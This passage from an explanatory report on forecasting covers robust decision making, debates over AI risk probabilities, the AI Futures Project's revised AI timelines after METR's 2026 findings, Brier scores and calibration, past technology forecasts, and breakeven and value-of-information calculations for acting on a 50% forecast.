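| 2045 | High | −50 | 0 | −8 |
| 2045 | Low | −60 | 0 | −8 |

The company then looks for the conditions in which each plan fails. Suppose it counts a plan as failing if it ends up more than $30 million behind the best plan for the same future. The full factory fails if the battery arrives in 2045, whatever the demand. The plan to build nothing fails if demand is high and the battery arrives by 2035.

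The fourth step is to repair a plan. Because the full factory fails only when the battery is late, the company can buy the site now and start building only after the battery passes a durability test. It runs this new plan through the same futures and finds that it fails in none of them. If it had failed in any, the company would have revised the plan and run it again.

Finally, the company asks which probabilities would change its choice. If the two 2045 futures are equally likely to each other, and the four earlier ones are equally likely to each other, the repaired plan has the highest expected value whenever the chance of a 2045 arrival is between about 14% and 71%. Two directors who put that chance at 20% and 70% can therefore agree on the plan.

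To maximise expected value, by contrast, the company would need probabilities for all six futures. This approach does better on average if those probabilities are good. If the chance of a late arrival were known to be 5%, the full factory would be worth about $5 million more than the repaired plan. But if the company built the full factory because it believed the chance was 5%, and the real chance was 50%, it would give up about $20 million in expected value.

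Robust decision making still depends on judgment. The company chose which futures to include, and it could not test a plan against a future nobody thought of. It also chose what counts as failure. With a limit of $15 million instead of $30 million, the repaired plan would fail in the first future, where it earns $20 million less than the full factory. The full factory fails in two of the six futures, but that doesn't mean its chance of failure is one in three, because the futures need not be equally likely.

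Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend AGI plans that governments can change when specific events occur. One such event is an AI system completing several-week software projects without human help. If that happens, they say, planners should revise any assumptions that depend on AGI being far away.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction should not be used in public policy. They say that a forecaster could justify such an estimate with data on similar events, a reliable theory or a good track record. Scientists have both data and physics for estimating the chance of asteroid impacts, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no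 similar events and no adequate theory for extinction from AI.

A forecaster's track record does not help much either, because ordinary forecasts hardly test skill with very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. A government that restricts people's freedom has to give them reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think such estimates are good enough reasons.

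Their objection applies much less to a 50% forecast for a new battery or an AI benchmark. They accept forecasts of such milestones because forecasters can build a track record. But they warn that a milestone precise enough to score may not matter much for policy. For example, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

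For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help across a range of probabilities, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. A later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, suggests, for example, that governments could improve the screening of synthetic biology orders and help hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software. These measures would help against an attack whether or not it involved AI. By contrast, keeping powerful AI away from dangerous users depends on a single safeguard, which could fail if models became much cheaper to train. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have invested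 too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are making forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. She worked for Metaculus, so she had an interest in defending forecasts, but her questions are fair. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion to prevent a $50 billion loss is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 2%, unless it has some other reason to refuse.

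A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that policies should also work if the risk is high. This is a problem for policies that rely on resilience, because humanity can't recover from extinction. Resilience measures also compete for money, and a government that can afford only some of them has to judge which dangers are more likely.

Hickman also points out that forecasts of unusual events can be useful. By 15 December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. On 9 February 2022, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Two days later, Metaculus users raised their forecast to 70%, and the invasion began on 24 February. This is only one success, and wars have far more precedents than extinction from AI does.

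As with Davidson's range, the disagreement matters only if it would change the decision. Screening synthetic biology orders may be worthwhile whether the probability is 0.25% or 12%. But if banning the release of open AI models is worthwhile only near 12%, the government has to explain why it believes the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that citing a survey average doesn't explain this.

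## Revising a forecast and checking its record

New evidence will soon make a planner's estimate out of date, whether it is a single probability or a range. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, is unusually open about revising its AI timelines. Every few months it publishes its model, predicted dates and reasoning, so outsiders can see which step changed the forecast.

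### From a trend to a date

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) sets out a simple model with three inputs. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model tracks the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so the model uses the excess over 1 and assumes that this excess doubles at regular intervals:

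months to arrival = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (present − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2x, a target of 20x, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

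| Input changed | Doublings needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | June 2029 |
| Target of 10x | 3.2 | December 2027 |
| Target of 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters more than the target, because the whole wait is proportional to it. The target looks like the least certain input, since nobody has seen an Automated Coder, but raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months.

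Estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers today vary surprisingly widely, from 1.04x to 4x. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, estimates by Anthropic's own staff averaged 4x. Using 1.04x instead of 4x would delay the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by more than two and a half years, to spring 2030.

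The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's staff, whose estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of that jump came from one model ahead of the company's long-run trend, and correcting for it gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months because he gave some weight to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still right if employees always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, but it is too short if they exaggerate more each year.

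The group's full model lets growth speed up as AI takes over more of the work. Each forecaster adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90th percentiles were much further apart, at April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. These dates assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a planner who expects governments to slow them down should add time.

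Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when two other methods, based on METR's time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be. According to the fuller text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

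### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The year in the title was the mode, the single most likely year, though many readers took it for the group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians.

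The medians below are for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the AI Futures Project treats as AGI. Those up to January 2026 come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
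| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that the group had delayed its prediction, but they were comparing its old mode, 2027, with new medians. Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 and moved two or three years later, and he had never been confident of 2027.

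Much of that delay came from repairs to the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down a shift of about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031, in its model's date for a milestone close to the Automated Coder. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI helps research before it fully automates coding. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it contained a bug. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added a year, and including the computing power that experiments need added another. Revised estimates of other inputs, partly in response to new data, added the remaining year.

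The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier in response to new evidence. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

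The biggest jump followed METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

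Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches this speed five months later, around April 2027. Even the most aggressive of their own August models gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November. The forecasters all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, because the AI must also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers do. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group's November forecasts for AGI before the end of 2027 range from 35% to 65%.

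The forecasters' methods give dates for the superhuman researcher that differ by more than a year. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028, while extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the August model many times and keeping only the runs that reach 1.7x by November. This is a legitimate way to apply Bayes' rule, but it relies heavily on a few unusual runs of a model whose prediction had just been badly wrong. The forecasters looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

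Outsiders can check only part of the argument. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) notes that a published curve supports the 1.9 figure, while the 80% figure depends much more on internal documents. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

### Expected changes of mind

A forecaster who expects new evidence to raise or lower her forecast, on average, should revise it now. Suppose an engineer gives a new battery a 50% chance of being on sale by 2035. A durability test is due next month, and she thinks the battery has a 60% chance of passing. She would raise her forecast to 70% if it passed and lower it to 40% if it failed. The average of her possible forecasts after the test, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%, which is inconsistent with her present 50%. She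 should either raise her forecast to 58% today or accept that a failure would lower it to 20%.

Only the average of a forecaster's possible future forecasts has to equal her current one. With a constant hazard of 13% a year, a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within five years. After a year without it, the chance of meeting the original deadline drops to 43%. The forecaster has an 87% chance of moving down by 7 points and a 13% chance of moving up by 50, and these cancel out. She can reasonably predict that she will probably become slightly more pessimistic. Median dates don't follow the averaging rule exactly, but they tend to move later in years without the milestone for the same reason.

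At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update to be earlier, but he left his median unchanged. If he trusted the information, he should have used it at once. He may have wanted time to assess it. He also thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow down, so a larger move to later dates was possible. In April he moved his median earlier.

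When a forecaster makes a long run of revisions in one direction, each revision may be too small. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each of these five changes had been equally likely to be later or earlier, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16. This suggests, though not conclusively, that he changed his forecast too little each time. He has said that at first he discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI were biased towards them. His next two changes were to later years, so anyone who expected the run to continue would have been wrong.

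When a forecaster's median moves by several years, a planner has reason to ask what changed. If the forecaster fixed a bug, the world hasn't changed and the old forecast was worse than it looked. If a measurement changed, the planner can examine it. The planner should also look up the probability for the year that matters to the plan. A university admitting software engineering students who will graduate in 2031 might have watched Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder move from late 2029 to mid-2028 to November 2027. Each time, he thought the milestone was more likely than not to arrive before those students graduated.

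Swings this large also make it unwise to build a plan around the most recently forecast date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers a plan bad if it assumes that superintelligence cannot arrive in 2027 or has no fallback in case it hasn't arrived by the end of that year.

### The Brier score

The most common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between that number and the forecast, so the best score is 0 and the worst is 1.

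| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the breakthrough happens. An expert who has studied the question for a year therefore gets the same score as someone who says "fifty-fifty" because she has no idea.

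If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, her average score is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can reduce q × (1 − q), which comes from the event's unpredictability. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for being wrong about the chance. It disappears when p equals q, so forecasters do best by saying what they believe. The penalty is small near the middle of the scale. Someone who says 50% when the true chance is 70% scores 0.25 on average instead of 0.21, and a difference of 0.04 takes many events to detect.

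Under this formula, a planner also can't fairly compare the scores of people who answered different questions. Someone who correctly gives each coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads scores 0.25, while anyone who forecasts sunrises scores almost 0. For a fair comparison, the planner needs to score people on the same questions or compare each person's score with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting that nothing will change.

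### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose a planner collects all the events to which a forecaster gave 50%, and wonders whether such events actually happen 70% of the time. The usual standards for a statistical test are a 5% risk of accusing a well-calibrated forecaster and an 80% chance of catching a badly calibrated one. The number of outcomes required is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5))² ≈ 47

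The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. If a forecaster gives 47 events a 50% chance each and is well calibrated, about 23 or 24 should happen, and 31 or more would suggest the true rate is higher. At a true rate of 70%, about 33 should happen. Telling 50% from 60% takes 194 outcomes, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. At ten such events a year, a forecaster would need almost five years to collect 47 outcomes and about nineteen to collect 194.

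The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, which forecasts about AI are not. A single advance in training can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science in the same month. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then n outcomes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 47 outcomes are worth about three. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, since the total can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3. A planner learns more from questions spread over different fields and years.

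### The recent record on AI

In October 2026 Todd compared eighteen months of AI progress with his own earlier expectations and those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders. In the table, FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
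| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
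| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most other people's but still far too low. He had not expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

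Todd thinks some things went no faster than people expected. Most forecasters thought AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. His own revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. He also chose which forecasts to review. Nearly all of them depend on the same burst of progress, so the table has far fewer independent tests than rows.

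The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger set of questions in a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the chance that each group gave to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

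| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. The outcomes are closely related, so the real advantage is much smaller. Over all the questions in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

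Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The same people underestimated one technology and overestimated others, so predicting faster progress in every technology forecast would have made many of them worse.

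Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

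The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, nearly 28 years earlier, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given the milestone a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such results in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

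Researchers who gave a median of 2054 could still have thought 2026 possible, and one early arrival is only one outcome by which to judge their forecast. But a median of 2054 puts half the probability after that year, and few people with such a forecast would have prepared for 2026.

### Older technology forecasts

Past technology forecasts have more often been too early than too late. In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), and a panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, which is poor calibration for forecasts labelled "very likely". In computing and communications, however, about 80% had arrived. Chips kept getting cheaper and faster at a steady rate, while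 most of the other fields had no such trend.

AI has a record of forecasts that were far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers' speed with the brain's and expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it an even chance by 2028.

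The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record for forecasts based on computing power, at least compared with what most people thought at the time. Its own model also uses computing power, so it has a reason to favor the method. The dates Kurzweil and Legg predicted have not arrived yet, and people remember their forecasts partly because those dates now look plausible. Still, together with the 2022 tournament, the record suggests that extending a long, steady trend works better than judging by how hard an invention feels.

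### Whether to move today's forecasts earlier

Forecasters who have underestimated AI for the past eighteen months should move all their dates a few years earlier only if they are still making the mistakes that caused the error. Todd found two such mistakes in his own work. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then followed the new one. He also misread benchmark scores by overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, which is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, so moving his dates even earlier to compensate for them would count the same errors twice.

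The best case for earlier dates comes from evidence about the present. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if METR is right, AI already speeds up research more than he had realised and is improving faster, so full automation of AI research is closer and approaching more quickly. In the three-parameter model, this would mean a higher present speed-up and a shorter doubling time. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks many people were only catching up with what AI companies had been saying for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that others now expect superintelligence that year.

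In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues against a large shift. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause of the acceleration, but not growth in the computing power used for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as its trend implies, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, according to a model by Greenblatt. Some increase is likely, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive.

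He also doubts the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff, which reached 12x in an informal poll in October 2026. In Greenblatt's model, even a 7x speed-up would mean that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. OpenAI put a similar choice to its own researchers, and their median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use current AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3x. That figure is probably too low, because the comparison leaves out the help that researchers already got from GPT-5.2.

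This dispute makes a large difference to the date in the three-parameter model. If we start in November 2026 and keep Kokotajlo's doubling time and target, a present speed-up of 7x puts the Automated Coder in summer 2027, and 1.3x puts it in spring 2029. (This is only a rough guide, because the model is about coding and the surveys cover research as a whole.) A careful study of how fast researchers work with and without AI would therefore do more to settle the date than collecting more opinions.

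Tadepalli's other main objection is to the milestone METR measured, which was the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate its own research soon, but expect it to get stuck on work where results are hard to check or data is slow to collect. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so being right about FrontierMath is also weak evidence of being right about AGI.

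Recent history is also a reason not to react too strongly to a few months of data. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. That was fast, but slower than the very rapid progress he had thought possible for the year. In the second half of 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their medians to later dates, but by April 2026 they had begun to move them back.

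The evidence therefore supports earlier dates for milestones that a computer can check, such as benchmark scores, proofs and coding tasks, where the faster trend has now lasted more than two years. The case for an earlier AGI date is weaker. A forecaster who moves her median earlier because of METR's findings should keep a long right tail, since those findings don't rule out obstacles that would delay AGI. A planner who receives a revised date can ask the forecaster whether it includes the 2026 data. If it doesn't, he should ask for a new forecast instead of subtracting a few years himself.

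## When fifty percent is enough to act

A planner with an up-to-date forecast of 50% still needs to compare what a project costs with what it would earn before deciding whether to go ahead. The same forecast can be a good reason to pursue one project and drop another.

### The breakeven probability

Suppose a manufacturer can spend $40 million now on capacity to produce a new kind of solar panel that nobody yet knows how to make cheaply. The capacity pays $100 million (in today's money) if the breakthrough arrives in time, and nothing otherwise.

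If p is the chance that the breakthrough arrives in time, the expected value of building, or its average gain, is (in millions of dollars)

100 × p − 40

If a company can spend $40 million on capacity that will be worth $100 million if the breakthrough happens and nothing otherwise, its expected gain at a 50% chance is $10 million. A company that goes by expected value should therefore build. The expected gain falls to zero at 40%, the breakeven probability, which here is the cost divided by the payoff. A 50% forecast favors building only when breakeven is lower than 50%. If the capacity cost $60 million, breakeven would be 60%, and the same forecast would be a reason not to build. If it cost $5 million, building would make sense even at 6%.

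Weather forecasters use the same rule for precautions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, which is worth taking whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10%. Doctors have a version for deciding whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*, the threshold is

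1 / (1 + benefit / harm)

where the benefit is what treatment does for a patient who has the disease, and the harm is what it does to one who doesn't. In the solar example the benefit is $60 million and the harm is $40 million, which gives 40% again.

Applying the rule to the stated probability is a mistake if the forecaster is badly calibrated. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) shows that the planner should then use how often events follow such a forecast. If the events that an engineer puts at 50% happen only 35% of the time, the manufacturer should treat her 50% as 35% and not build.

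The formula also assumes that the payoff stays the same whatever the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that this assumption is wrong for many medical decisions, and it can be wrong in business too. If rivals hear the same forecast and build their own capacity, the payoff might drop from $100 million to $80 million. The breakeven probability would then rise to 50%, and the expected gain would disappear.

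### Treating "unproven" as "no"

Some people take a 50% chance to mean that nobody has shown the breakthrough will happen, so they plan as if it won't. Forethought compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't. A solar manufacturer that refuses to build at 50% for the same reason gives up $10 million on average.

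Health workers' thresholds for treating tuberculosis can be much higher than the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that asked health workers how likely the disease had to be before they would treat it. In Rwanda, 28 health workers gave an average of 52.5%. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%, or 11.9% after allowing for cost and for the regret of treating someone needlessly. Among 242 health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the stated threshold was 25% and the calculated ones were between 2% and 6%.

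These health workers may have had reasons that the calculation left out, such as a shortage of beds or drugs. They also seem to consider it worse to harm a patient by treating than by failing to treat. But for that preference alone to explain the move from 2.8% to 52.5%, they would have to give harm from treatment nearly forty times as much weight, and few people would openly defend that weighting.

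Researchers who analyse clinical trials have had a similar argument about statistical significance. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* argues that the choice between two treatments should depend only on their average net benefits, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* re-analysed a trial of a treatment that saved money and improved health, as if it had enrolled fewer patients. With a smaller sample, the trial was more likely to miss statistical significance, but the case for adopting the treatment hardly changed.

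A director may still have a good reason to say no at 50%. She may weigh losses more heavily than gains. In the solar example, with equal chances of gaining $60 million and losing $40 million, refusing makes sense if a lost dollar matters to her more than 1.5 times as much as a gained one. She should say so, because the same weight ought to apply to her other decisions. Or she may suspect that the people proposing the project have exaggerated its chances. She should then replace their 50% with her own estimate and compare that with 40%, without also demanding near certainty, because that would correct for the exaggeration twice.

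### What it is worth to know the answer

Before spending $40 million, the manufacturer might pay for a better forecast. The most it should pay is the value of perfect information, which is how much better it would do on average if, before deciding, it knew whether the breakthrough would arrive in time.

With perfect information, the company would build only when the breakthrough was coming, and would earn $60 million when it did. Its expected gain would be 60 × p. Without the information, its expected gain is the larger of 100 × p − 40 and zero. The value of perfect information is the difference between these two expected gains.

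| Chance of arrival in time | Expected gain with perfect information | Expected gain without it | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 million | 0 (don't build) | $6 million |
| 40% | $24 million | 0 (either) | $24 million |
| 50% | $30 million | $10 million (build) | $20 million |
| 90% | $54 million | $50 million (build) | $4 million |

The last column can be calculated more quickly. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes this value as the loss from having to decide before the uncertainty is resolved. At 50% the company builds and wastes $40 million half the time, so uncertainty costs it $20 million on average. At 90% it wastes the $40 million only one time in ten, so the average cost is $4 million.

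At the breakeven probability of 40%, building and not building are equally good on average. Further forecasting is worth most there because the company would have a large chance of regretting either choice. At 90%, a consultant who charges $5 million is too expensive even if she is never wrong.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, and *Beyond expected values* (2023) points out that none can be worth more than perfect information. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the breakthrough is coming. If the company starts at 50%, a good result raises its estimate to 80% and a bad one lowers it to 20%. It would build only after a good result, and the study is worth $10 million, half as much as perfect information. If the company starts at 90%, a bad result still leaves its estimate at 69%, so it would build anyway and the study is worth nothing. By the same arithmetic,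 this study is useful only if the starting estimate is between about 14% and 73%. De Rooij and colleagues similarly advise doctors to order a test only if the result could change the treatment.

*Cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical cell or gene therapy cure* simulated a cure for sickle cell disease 10,000 times. For a health system willing to pay $115,000 for a year of healthy life, the cure and existing care were equally likely to be the better value, and resolving all uncertainty before choosing between them was worth $224,100 per patient. At $150,000, the cure was the better value in 66% of the simulations, and the value of resolving the uncertainty fell to $88,900 per patient.

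The value of information grows with the stakes as well as with closeness to breakeven. In *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management*, it kept rising beyond the points where the options tied, because mistakes became more costly as the health system placed a higher monetary value on health.

Information cannot have a negative value for someone who maximises expected value, since she can always ignore it. The planner who would pay to avoid a technician's report was following a different rule, worst-case expected value. But information is only useful if it arrives before the money is spent. For advanced AI, Forethought expects the uncertainty about dates to last until the events are upon us, so a government that waits for a firm date may get one too late to use it.

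### Which date to prepare for

So far the manufacturer has only had to choose between yes and no, but often it must decide when to have the capacity ready. Capacity stands idle if it is ready too early, and rivals take the sales if it is ready too late.

Suppose each year of being early costs e and each year of being late costs l. Let F be the chance that the breakthrough has already arrived by the planned date. Putting the date off by a year saves e if the breakthrough hasn't arrived, and costs an extra l if it has. The delay is worthwhile as long as e × (1 − F) is greater than l × F, so the best date is the one at which

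F = e / (e + l)

If a year of being late costs a company nine times as much as a year of being early, the company should be ready by the date when the chance of a breakthrough reaches 10%. In an invented forecast with a 10% chance of arrival by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 90% by 2045, that date is 2028.

| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Percentile to prepare for | Date |
|---|---|---|
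| Nine times as much | 10th | 2028 |
| The same | 50th | 2031 |
| One ninth as much | 90th | 2045 |

The median arrival date is the right date to be ready only when being a year late costs the same as being a year early. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) makes this point about forecasts in general. If a year of lateness costs nine times as much as a year of idle capacity, and the chance that the technology has arrived rises evenly from 10 percent in 2028 to 50 percent in 2031, then being ready in 2031 instead of 2028 costs as much, on average, as six extra years of idle capacity.

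It may already be too late to meet the best date. If the capacity takes three years to build and the company starts at the end of 2026, the capacity can't be ready in 2028. The company should start at once, because each further year of delay raises the expected cost.

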